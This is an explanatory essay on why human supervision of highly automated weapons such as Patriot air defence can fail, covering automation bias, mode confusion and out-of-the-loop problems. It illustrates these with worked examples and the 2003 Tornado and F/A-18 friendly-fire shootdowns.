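# How Human-Machine Interaction Degrades the Performance of Highly Automated Weapon Systems

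## What the operator of an automated weapon does

A highly automated weapon system carries out most of the steps between detecting a target and attacking it, while a person supervises, approves or stops its actions. The best-known examples are air-defence systems, which protect ships, bases and cities against aircraft and missiles. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) cites estimates that 89 states operate air-defence systems and that the warships of more than 45 states together carry about 2,000 short-range ones.

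Militaries divide the work this way because a computer can follow many objects at once and react within seconds, whereas people cope better with unplanned situations. But an operator may accept a wrong identification, reject a right one, lose track of what is happening in the air, or expect the machine to wait when it is about to fire. Hostile missiles may then get through, or the crew may attack its own or allied forces by mistake (friendly fire).

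An operator in the loop must authorise the weapon before it fires, while an operator on the loop oversees a weapon that acts by itself unless the operator intervenes. Engineers also call the second arrangement supervisory control. Patriot, a truck-mounted missile system that the U.S. Army first fielded in 1984, offers both. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that a person must authorise each engagement in semi-automatic mode, whereas in automatic mode the system fires unless a person halts it.

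*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, which runs from a computer that gives no help to one that ignores the operator. At level five the computer acts if the operator approves, and at level six it acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time. Patriot's two modes fit these adjacent levels. If a distracted operator does nothing, the system holds fire at level five but launches a missile at level six.

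Writers use "in the loop" and "on the loop" differently. For Bode and Watts, a person who chooses the target is in the loop, and a person who only approves targets that a program has selected is on the loop. A Patriot crew in semi-automatic mode is therefore in the loop by Hawley's usage but arguably on the loop by Bode and Watts's. Hawley's usage is more common among engineers of such systems.

### One engagement, step by step

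A Patriot battery has one radar, up to eight launchers and a truck-mounted control shelter, which is the only part with people inside during an air battle. An officer and an enlisted operator sit at two consoles in the shelter. One starts and monitors engagements while the other makes sure the battery does not fire on friendly aircraft. A battalion control post coordinates up to six batteries. The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a field manual for these crews, divides an engagement into nine steps, from searching for targets to assessing whether they were destroyed. The manual describes the 1980s system, which the Army has upgraded several times since, but the steps show where a person can act and where the software has already done so.

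Search and tracking are automatic in both modes. The software steers the radar beam through an assigned sector and opens a track for each object it detects. A track is a running record of the object's position, motion and assigned identity. The battalion's computer compares the track with those of other batteries. Operators can narrow the search or drop a track, but the Army advised them not to change the search sector in normal conditions.

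The software must then determine what the object is and whose it is. *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of a later Army manual, lists these as separate radar functions, classification and identification. The 1987 manual, which predates Patriot's first upgrade against ballistic missiles, has no separate classification step. Once Patriot had to deal with both aircraft and missiles, classification mattered a great deal, because the crew has much less time to respond to a track that the software classifies as an incoming missile.

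The software identifies each track by scoring it against criteria that the crew or the battalion entered beforehand: whether the object came from friendly or hostile territory, whether it keeps to a safe-passage corridor and a safe speed, and whether it is jamming the radar. Friendly signs add points and hostile signs subtract them. Every few seconds, the software uses the total to assign a label such as friend, assumed friend, unknown or hostile. The exact weights are secret, but there are separate sets for peacetime, heightened alert and war.

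One of the criteria is the reply to IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer with a valid code. A valid reply in Mode 4, the encrypted military code, immediately makes the track a "true friend", whatever its score. Under *FM 44-46*, an Army manual on short-range air defence, a missing or incorrect reply means that the target is unknown, not hostile.

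Identification can be set to automatic or manual independently of the engagement mode, and the U.S. Army preferred the automatic setting. An operator in semi-automatic mode can therefore be in the loop for the shot even when the software assigned the "hostile" label that is the main reason for the shot. Operators can overrule nearly every label, but they need a reason to do so and enough time to find one.

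Next the software checks whether the rules in force allow an engagement. Higher headquarters sets one of three weapons control statuses for all or parts of the battery's area. Under "weapons free" the automatic mode can engage hostile and unknown tracks, under "weapons tight" only hostile ones, and under "weapons hold" none. An operator may still engage a hostile track manually under "weapons hold". Tracks labeled friendly are never eligible, so an operator would have to relabel one as hostile before firing on it.

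For each eligible track the software works out how long the crew can wait:

time to last launch = time until the target reaches the defended place − flight time of the interceptor

If an aircraft is 60 seconds from an airfield and the interceptor needs 20 seconds to meet it, 40 seconds remain to launch the interceptor. The software re-ranks the queue of threats every second. The list on the operator's screen keeps its old order until the operator presses a switch, and a blinking track number is the only sign that the order has changed.

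The two modes differ at the launch decision. In semi-automatic mode, the operator works down the queue and presses the engage switch for each target, ideally once the software predicts a good chance of a hit and before the time to last launch runs out. In automatic mode, a countdown runs beside each track and the system engages at zero unless the operator gives a hold or cease-fire command or labels the track friendly. Crews can require a track to stay on the list for a review period of 0 to 30 seconds before the system may fire. If they set it to zero, the operator has no guaranteed time to veto the engagement.

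The last checks are again automatic in both modes. The software picks a launcher and sends a final IFF query. A valid Mode 4 reply cancels the engagement, and a valid reply in one of the older, unencrypted modes puts it on hold. If the IFF equipment is out of order, the software proceeds without the check. After launch, the crew can still abort the missile in flight. The software then assesses whether the missile hit, and the Army told operators to intervene only if they had definite information.

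Of the nine steps, only the launch decision always needs a person in semi-automatic mode, and no step does in automatic mode. Hawley still regards the two modes as fundamentally different. He considers semi-automatic Patriot a modest advance on the earlier Hawk missile system, but sees the automatic mode as close to all or nothing, with few points at which a crew could influence an engagement already under way.

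The sources disagree about which mode the Army wanted crews to use. Hawley recalls that the guidance at Patriot's first fielding forbade the automatic mode, and he dates the Army's unwarranted trust in it to the period after the 1991 Gulf War. The 1987 manual names automatic engagement as the preferred mode because of the "anticipated intensity of future conflicts". Both may be right about their own years. The manual, however, was written at the time, and it shows that the Army officially preferred automatic fire at least four years before the war that Hawley blames for this trust.

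### Fast missiles and crowded skies

The case for automatic fire is strongest against ballistic missiles. Suppose a radar begins to track an aircraft and a ballistic missile 100 kilometres from the airfield it protects, and an interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach either. The aircraft, at 250 metres per second, would arrive in 400 seconds, which leaves 380 seconds for all the steps before launch. The missile, at 1,500 metres per second, would arrive in 67 seconds, which leaves 47. If ten missiles came together and one operator had to approve ten launches in turn, the operator would have less than five seconds for each.

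Hawley is otherwise wary of the automatic mode, but accepts that such engagements are too complex and too short for operators to approve each step, and that a large raid could overwhelm operators who tried. Bode and Watts argue that even when operators keep the power to approve, a system running at machine speed can in practice leave them only a limited time to veto.

Hawley learned from one of the contractor's engineers that Patriot's automatic engagement logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Missing a warhead would have been catastrophic, so commanders would have accepted a high risk of error. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in airspace it shares with friendly fighters and airliners. Tracks there are more ambiguous, and misidentifying one can kill an allied crew.

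Commanders can reduce the danger to friendly aircraft in advance, for instance by declaring "weapons hold" over the areas where those aircraft refuel. They can also reserve automatic fire for missiles, but this protects aircraft only if the software can tell them from missiles. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft after the system had reported missiles.

### Terms for what goes wrong

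Brittleness is a machine's inability to handle situations outside those it was designed for. Identification software is brittle if it labels a damaged friendly aircraft hostile because the aircraft is returning outside its assigned corridor with a broken transponder.

The other terms describe the people at the console. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. A person makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, as when an operator approves a shot at the damaged aircraft because the screen shows it as hostile. A person makes an error of omission by missing something the machine did not flag, as when a guard overlooks a drone in plain view on a camera because no alarm has sounded. Complacency is reduced checking of a machine that has usually worked. For example, a crew that has seen a month of correct labels may stop comparing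 tracks with the day's list of friendly flights. The terms overlap, since a complacent crew is likely to make errors of omission, but complacency concerns how much people check, while automation bias concerns what they end up believing or doing.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable than the alternative. After one false alarm, a crew might insist on identifying every track by hand, even though its own error rate is higher than the machine's. Hawley calls something close to this "under-trust" and warns that operators who supervise too tightly can limit the system's performance in the kind of raid for which it is needed.

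Situation awareness means knowing what is around you, what it means and what it is about to do. Hawley and colleagues take this three-part definition from the psychologist Mica Endsley. A battery officer has situation awareness if he sees a new track, recognises it as a friendly tanker on its way home, and expects it to cross the battery's sector in two minutes. Mode confusion is a narrower term for acting on a false belief about which operating mode the machine is in, and so about what it will do next. An operator who thinks the battery is in semi-automatic mode may leave a doubtful track in the queue while he telephones the battalion. If the battery is actually in automatic mode, it may fire before anyone answers.

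### Weapons that fire and systems that recommend

The same errors can occur with decision-support systems, which analyse data and recommend targets or actions but do not themselves fire. Hawley and colleagues describe how Missile Minder, an American command-post computer that preceded Patriot, recommended which air-defence unit should engage which threat. Operators could also let it generate the commands automatically, and with Patriot the designers moved part of that decision logic into the weapon. Patriot's semi-automatic mode still combines recommending with firing, since its ranked queue is a recommendation and its engage switch launches a missile.

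When a weapon is in automatic mode, a wrong label and an inattentive operator are enough to cause a mistaken attack. With a decision-support system, people still have to order the strike and carry it out, so a bad recommendation does harm only if they accept it. They often have longer to check it than a Patriot crew does, which makes a failure to check harder to blame on the machine's speed alone.

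### Three baselines for degraded performance

Joint performance is how well the person and the machine do the task together. It is measured by how many hostile targets they engage, how many friendly or civilian ones they spare, and how long they take. Performance is degraded relative to a baseline, which may be the person working alone, the machine working alone, or the performance the designers promised. The figures below are invented results for a test with 20 hostile and 80 friendly aircraft.

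| | Hostile aircraft engaged (of 20) | Friendly aircraft fired on (of 80) | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Machine alone | 19 | 6 | 5 |
| Person and machine together | 16 | 4 | 15 |
| Designers' promise | 19 | 1 | 10 |

If each missed enemy and each shot at a friendly aircraft counts as one error, the person alone makes ten errors, the machine alone seven, and the pair eight, so the pair does better than the person but worse than the machine. If a shot at a friendly aircraft counts as much as five missed enemies, the error scores are 18 for the person, 31 for the machine, and 24 for the pair, so the pair does better than the machine but worse than the person. Under either weighting, the pair falls short of the promise that it would outperform both.

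The choice of baseline also matters in real disputes. Hawley and colleagues report an argument by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens that designers should weigh the need for active human participation even where it lowers performance below what full automation could achieve in theory. That loss is degradation when the baseline is the machine alone, but the three researchers think it can be acceptable if it keeps a person able to step in when the automation fails. The comparison also assumes that the person contributes something. Hawley holds that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, in which case the crew and machine together are no different from the machine alone.

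The fair baseline depends on what commanders could have used instead. No crew could defeat a ballistic-missile raid by hand, so the machine alone is a better baseline there than the person alone. Against aircraft in mixed traffic, a crew with less automation is a realistic alternative. The performance that designers promised matters most to people deciding whether to buy or deploy a system, and Hawley observes that newly automated systems rarely achieve it. Outsiders can seldom measure the shortfall. The U.S. Army, for example, put Patriot's effectiveness data in a separate, classified manual.

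## Theory: why a person and a machine can do worse together

A person and a machine can fall short of what designers promised because of how the designers divided the work. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts advised engineers to give people and machines the tasks each does best. Hawley and colleagues describe a simpler rule that followed as machines improved. The rule, which they credit to Alphonse Chapanis, is to let the machine do whatever it can. This often makes sense for an individual task, because improving a machine's reliability costs less than improving a person's. But it leaves the operator with the tasks that were too hard or too expensive to automate.

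The tasks that automation leaves to people are called residual functions, and together they can make an unreasonable job in two ways. The workload may not suit a person, and too little work can cause more trouble than too much. The tasks may also not fit together, so the operator never develops a mental model of how the system turns inputs into outputs. For example, an air-defence operator might enter identification criteria in the morning, watch a quiet screen until evening, and then have twenty seconds to overrule a label that neither earlier task has prepared him to judge.

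### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains how the tasks left over from automation affect the people who have to do them. Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them, yet still rely on them for the tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate. Usually this means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

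Automation weakens an operator's ability to take over. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has only watched for months may handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades, because people recall best what they use often, and classroom teaching is no substitute for practice. An operator who must suddenly take over has minimal information about the current state of the process, whereas operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Yet takeovers require more skill than ordinary operation, because they usually happen when something has gone wrong.

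Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies which found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them to faults, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The machine may also hide a fault by correcting for it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine. The crew did not know about the problem until the autopilot could no longer compensate and the jet fell thousands of feet.

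Bainbridge's most serious irony is a problem of logic more than of attention. Engineers install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account. The person then cannot check each decision as it happens, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. No Patriot operator, for example, could recalculate the queue of threats as fast as the software re-ranks it. It is unclear how human judgement that was not good enough to make a decision could be good enough to approve it.

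If this argument is right, operators should do worse just after taking over from the machine than people who were in control all along, and worse still the longer they have gone without practice. Crews who once worked manually should outperform later crews who never did. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because they need a person least often. *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, a later review by Barry Strauch, adds that removing operators from a system does not eliminate human error, because people remain part of the system elsewhere.

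Not all of this applies to weapons. A Patriot operator never steers the interceptor, so the skill at risk is judging doubtful tracks rather than manual control. A plant operator can often shut the process down and think. The equivalent for an air-defence crew is to hold fire, which is safe only if the track is not an attacker. Bainbridge thought that failures that unfold within seconds require a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the process.

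### Out of the loop

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris explain why operators of automated systems can lack a current picture of the situation. Automation lowers their situation awareness by making them less vigilant and more complacent, turning them from active into passive processors of information, and changing the feedback they receive. When the automation fails, low awareness, and perhaps lost skill, makes them slow to decide what to do. Endsley and Kiris tested people on a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, and concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause of the lost awareness.

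Shorter shifts and stricter discipline might solve the problem if inattention were the whole cause. But if passive processing is the cause, even an alert operator who watches every track will understand less than one who has to identify the tracks himself. The theory then predicts that operators who make more of the decision themselves recover faster from a failure.

The military terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" do not match psychologists' use of "out of the loop". Kaber and Endsley class three roles as out of the loop: the supervisor who decides when to intervene, the monitor who waits for a critical event, and the passive processor who accepts or rejects what another controller does. An operator who approves launches in semi-automatic mode is in the loop by the military definition, but out of the loop in the psychologists' sense if he only accepts or rejects the software's choices.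 Requiring human approval therefore does not ensure that the person who authorises the shot understands the situation.

Regaining awareness takes time. Endsley (2000), in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, analysed the crash of an airliner near Cali, Colombia. The crew selected a navigation beacon by its one-letter code, but the letter stood for a different beacon in the flight computer, and the aircraft turned away from the airport. The pilots needed more than a minute to notice and, by Endsley's account, several more minutes to work out what the automation was doing. Meanwhile they kept descending, apparently unaware of how close they were to the ground. An operator facing a ballistic missile may have less time for the whole engagement than that crew took to notice the turn.

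As a system becomes more capable and reliable, its operators become less aware and less likely to take over successfully, a problem that Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) calls the "automation conundrum." Keeping people partly involved may help. In *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human-Machine System Performance*, pilots who kept the final decision to release a weapon responded faster on a separate monitoring task than pilots under full automation. But *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes the evidence for medium levels of automation as mixed, so the benefit probably depends on which part of the task the person keeps.

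### Too much reliance and too little

Bainbridge and Endsley mostly explain why people fail to step in. People also reject machines that are right. Parasuraman and Riley put both errors in one framework in *Humans and Automation* (1997). They call over-reliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or underuse "disuse". Misuse covers automation bias and complacency. Disuse includes more than algorithm aversion, since an operator may have good reason to ignore a poor machine.

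The likelihood of misuse depends on the operator's workload, how reliable and consistent the machine is, and how clearly it shows its own state. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene.

Disuse commonly begins with false alarms. Designers set an alarm's threshold to catch nearly every dangerous event, without allowing for how rare such events are (their base rate). Most alarms are then false, and operators learn to ignore them or switch them off. Operators may also reject a machine for other reasons, as some did with automated controllers in paper mills (Lee and See). Work by John Lee and Neville Moray, cited by Hawley and colleagues, found that trust recovers slowly after a failure, and that operators distrust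 a machine with systematic faults until they understand the pattern.

Parasuraman and Riley place part of the blame on designers and managers. They use "abuse" to mean automating a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, which leaves the operator's role a by-product of the automation. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. The framework is more useful for classifying errors than for predicting them, since Parasuraman and Riley say that interacting factors and large differences between individuals make automation use hard to predict. Hawley likewise thinks specialists can predict very well what kinds of error will occur, but not when or how often.

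### A worked example

In an invented example, a radar follows 10,000 tracks, of which 10 are hostile and 9,990 are friendly or civilian. Its software flags 99% of the hostile tracks and 0.5% of the others, so it raises about 10 true alarms and 50 false ones.

chance that a flagged track is hostile = true alarms ÷ all alarms = 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 50) ≈ 17%

The software labels 99.5% of all tracks correctly, yet five of every six alarms are false. If 100 of the 10,000 tracks were hostile, the same software would raise 99 true alarms and about 50 false ones, so two of every three alarms would be true. Commanders who came to trust the system during a heavy raid may therefore trust it too much on a quiet day, even though the software has not changed.

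Now a person reviews each alarm before the weapon fires. An independent reviewer, who examines the evidence afresh, vetoes 90% of the false alarms and 5% of the true ones. A deferential reviewer vetoes only 20% of the false alarms and 1% of the true ones. A distrustful reviewer, tired of false alarms, vetoes 98% of the false ones but also 40% of the true ones.

| | Hostile tracks engaged (of 10) | Other tracks engaged (of 9,990) |
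|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 9.9 | 50 |
| With independent reviewer | 9.4 | 5 |
| With deferential reviewer | 9.8 | 40 |
| With distrustful reviewer | 5.9 | 1 |

The deferential reviewer prevents only 10 of the 50 mistaken attacks, although an organisation chart would show the same human check for every reviewer. The distrustful reviewer spares four more friendly or civilian aircraft than the independent one but lets three or four more attackers through. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the attackers carry and who is aboard the spared aircraft.

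For the false engagements, the arithmetic is:

chance that an error passes = machine's error rate × chance that the person misses it, given that the machine erred

With the independent reviewer, this is 0.5% × 10% = 0.05%, or about 5 of the 9,990 tracks. With the deferential reviewer, it is 0.5% × 80% = 0.4%, or about 40.

### Why the two fail together

It is easy to forget that the reviewer's error rate has to be measured on the tracks that the machine gets wrong. Suppose testers find that a reviewer working alone misjudges 10% of tracks. Multiplying that 10% by the machine's 0.5% error rate gives the correct rate of joint error only if the reviewer is no more likely to err on those tracks than on others. There are several reasons to expect that he is more likely to err on them.

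Some tracks, such as a damaged friendly aircraft returning off its route, may fool a person for the same reasons that they fool the software. If all 50 false alarms come from such tracks and the reviewer judges only half of them correctly, there will be 25 mistaken attacks instead of 5, even though he does not defer to the machine at all.

The reviewer also sees the aircraft mainly through the machine. If the radar has merged two objects into one track, the screen shows him one object. The label also changes where he looks. Hawley and colleagues cite research by Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who found that relying on automated decisions can make people less attentive to contradictory information. If the commander has entered the wrong safe-passage corridor, the software will score the track against it, and the reviewer, briefed from the same order, will check the track against the same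 wrong corridor. A second reviewer at the same screen shares most of these weaknesses, so adding people reduces errors less than multiplying their individual error rates would suggest.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* also cites work by Robert Sorkin and David Woods showing that a person with an automated alarm may outperform the person alone only when the alarm's false-alarm rate is fairly low. Lowering the alarm's threshold to catch the last few hostile tracks causes more false alarms, so it may make the person and machine perform worse together even if it improves the machine's own performance.

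### When there is no time to review

So far the reviewer has had time to review every alarm. Suppose instead that all 60 alarms come within ten minutes and a careful review of each takes 30 seconds.

share of alarms reviewed = time available ÷ (number of alarms × time per review) = 600 ÷ (60 × 30) = one third

If the operator is on the loop, the weapon fires on the 40 alarms he has not reached. Even with the independent reviewer, the system makes about 35 mistaken attacks (33 that nobody reviewed and 2 that passed review) and engages 9.7 of the 10 hostile tracks. If the operator is in the loop, the weapon holds fire on those 40 alarms. Mistaken attacks fall to about 2, but the system engages only about 3 hostile tracks. These figures assume that true and false alarms arrive evenly mixed and that the operator takes them in order.

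An operator can avoid this choice by reviewing faster. He could review all 60 alarms at ten seconds each, but he would have to skip most of the checks that made his review independent, and his results would become more like those of the deferential reviewer. The records might still show that a person had approved every engagement.

### The dangerous middle ground

Hawley sums up these mechanisms with a phrase from the design researcher Donald Norman, the "dangerous middle ground" of automation, which lies between manual control and full, reliable automation. Brittle software still needs a person at a few critical moments, but supervising it weakens the vigilance and familiarity that the person needs at those moments. Hawley expected automated systems to remain in this middle ground for the foreseeable future.

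The formula above shows how a more reliable machine can fail to make the pair safer. Suppose an older machine raises false alarms on 2% of the 9,990 harmless tracks, and its wary operator fails to catch one in five of these errors. About 40 mistaken attacks follow. A newer machine raises a quarter as many false alarms, but its operator has come to trust it and misses four in five, so there are again about 40 mistaken attacks. If trust had grown slightly faster than reliability, there would have been more.

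This effect is limited because an operator cannot miss more errors than the machine makes. If the false-alarm rate falls below 0.4%, fewer than 40 mistaken attacks follow even if the operator approves everything. A machine can therefore become reliable enough to leave the middle ground, at least in the situations that its designers tested. Brittleness makes it hard to know when a system has reached that point, since an error rate measured in familiar conditions may be a poor guide to the rate in an unfamiliar war.

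### Normal accidents or preventable ones

The mechanisms explain why such errors happen, but not whether a well-run organisation could prevent them. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems it could not. If a system's parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee, and events follow one another too quickly for anyone to intervene, small faults will eventually combine into a disaster. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they result from the system's structure, even if they are rare. Extra safeguards may not help, since each adds parts that can interact. For example, Patriot units adopted a precaution between their two shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003, and a commander then misunderstood how it worked.

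High-reliability theory starts from organisations that seem to do better than Perrow would expect. Hawley cites the work of Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, whose examples include air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. People there stay alert to small signs of trouble and correct errors before they grow. Hawley concedes that this alertness is hard to keep up, and that several of these organisations had to build subcultures at odds with their parent services. He judged that Patriot units were not high-reliability organisations.

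The theories also differ over what people contribute. If operators are mainly a source of error, an organisation should standardise what they do. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues instead that variation in how people work is indispensable, and that few of the usual safety measures would succeed without it. Bainbridge had noticed the same tension. Managers train operators to follow instructions, but because procedures cannot cover every event, they also rely on operators to use their intelligence when the instructions do not apply.

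Hawley draws on both theories, which are compatible up to a point, because a good organisation may have fewer accidents without eliminating them. They disagree about how much organisation can achieve when the technology stays the same. One test would compare units that use the same weapon in similar airspace but differ in training, experience and reporting of near misses. If the better-run units make far fewer mistaken attacks, that would support high-reliability theory. If the units' rates are similar, and fall only when engineers simplify the system or commanders allow more time for decisions, that would support Perrow's view. Researchers would have to rate the units before looking at their accident records, because otherwise they might call a unit highly reliable only because it has not had an accident yet.

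Such a test is hard to run because mistaken attacks are rare. A unit that completes 100 engagements without one could still have a true rate as high as about 3% per engagement, because the usual 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. Few air-defence units fire that often, whereas controllers and carrier crews handle aircraft every day and learn from each near miss. Exercises and simulators can supply more trials, provided they include situations the crews have not rehearsed.

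## Patriot in Iraq, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews had to distinguish a few hostile missiles from many friendly aircraft. Coalition forces flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas that Patriot units were defending. The crews engaged all nine. They also shot down two allied jets, killing three airmen, and an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy one. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, judged the missile defence a substantial success but found that serious shortfalls had contributed to the three incidents.

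Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war. Crews were there to stop ballistic missiles and could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. A crew that followed the rules could therefore shoot down a jet only by mistaking it for a missile, or by firing at a nonexistent missile and hitting the jet.

### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles when its display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at it. The crew sent an IFF query, received no answer and fired. The interceptor hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed both men aboard instantly. This account comes from the RAF board of inquiry's findings in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft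 Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile based on its flight path and other characteristics. The criteria for that class were very broad because they covered the many types of missile available worldwide, and the jet met them as it started its descent to the base. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

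The software had already counted the lack of an IFF reply, among other characteristics, against the aircraft. When the crew queried the track and got no reply, they were repeating the same test, so the result added little evidence, though it may have seemed new to them.

The Tornado did not reply because its IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Ground crew had found the encrypted Mode 4 working before engine start, but the board saw no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification and the engagement. All coalition aircraft also used the unencrypted Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The board counted this as a contributory factor. The codes would have helped only if the fault had left Mode 1 working, and a power failure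 might have disabled every mode.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which may be why the codes were missing. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they had no data link to the wider air picture. The board thought that with a better picture they would have been more likely to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

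The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at less than ten seconds. The figures may measure different intervals, such as the whole time the label was on the screen and the time left once the track became urgent. The Ministry's figure is probably more reliable, because the RAF board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder. The difference matters because a minute might be enough for a radio call to the neighbouring battery, and ten seconds would not be.

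The board said that even a short delay would probably have saved the aircraft, because the software would have reclassified it when its flight path changed. But Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew had trained for generic threats, but not for those specific to Iraq or for spotting false alarms. The Ministry does not say which engagement mode the battery was using, but it describes the crew deciding to fire and launching. If that is right, the operators were in the loop and approved the system's wrong classification, which is an error of commission.

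U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and disciplined nobody. It concluded that the crew had fired within the rules and in "perceived self-defense", and that the failed transponder had led Patriot to misidentify the jet, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF board listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors. It also faulted the approach procedures, which did not account for the positions of the Patriot batteries, and the rules of engagement, which were too weak to protect a friendly aircraft once the software had labelled it a missile.

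### The F-16

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to a U.S. Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to a Central Command announcement reported in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. A radar lock does not prove that the battery was about to fire, and in this case the pilot misidentified the battery.

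The incident is still relevant to Patriot's performance because an air-defence battery loses much of its value if friendly pilots treat its radar as a threat. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* quotes one reaction to the strike: "That's one radar they can't target us with any more."

### The F/A-18: from standby to ready

After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted a second look at each target before the system fired. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby as a safeguard. The radar and software kept working, and a battery could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire a missile until somebody returned a launcher to ready status.

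The launcher status and the engagement mode were separate settings, and what the system did depended on both.

| Launchers | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Standby | No missile can leave | No missile can leave |
| Ready | System waits for an operator to authorise the shot | System fires unless somebody stops it |

While the launchers were on standby, both modes produced the same result, so nothing the system did would remind a commander which mode a battery was in. The difference appeared only when a launcher returned to ready.

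On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile over central Iraq. According to Hawley, there was no missile, and the track was later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. At the battalion command post, the tactical director, who oversaw the batteries' engagements, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted only to prepare for an engagement, which is all the order would have done in semi-automatic mode.

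But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The director either did not know this or did not remember it in the rush. The software was already set to engage a target and lacked only a launcher, so the first launcher to become available fired.

The battery was using the PAC-3, a newer interceptor that switches on its own seeker as it nears the target and destroys the target by colliding with it. The seeker searched for a ballistic missile where there was none and found a U.S. Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

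This is mode confusion in the strict sense. The safeguard had also changed the effect of a routine order. With launchers on standby and the software in automatic mode, the order "ready" was the last human decision before launch, but the person who gave it thought another would follow.

Keeping the launchers on standby probably did not make the shot more likely than having no safeguard at all. If the launchers had been at ready throughout, a battery in automatic mode would have fired at the false track unless somebody intervened. Standby gave the crews time for their second look, but the director had reason to believe a barrier remained, and so had less reason to finish checking before giving the order. Semi-automatic mode would have left the last decision with an operator, but would have somewhat slowed the response to real missiles. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011),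 Hawley calls standby a poor way to prevent automatic engagements. The Army later added a control named Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement.

### Two accounts of the same shot

Central Command published a different version in December 2004. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), that version says one battery mistook the F/A-18 for a missile and told the command post, which designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it and the unit it was defending. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command post ordered two missiles launched.

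| | Hawley | Central Command, in The Washington Post |
|---|---|---|
| What the radars tracked | A missile that did not exist | The F/A-18 itself |
| What the command post ordered | Launchers to ready | Two missiles launched |
| Discipline | An Army board recommended a reprimand | No action warranted |

The accounts conflict less than they appear to. Hawley considers the order to go to ready equivalent to an order to engage, so a brief official summary might have described it as one. A board can also recommend a reprimand that its superiors decide not to issue.

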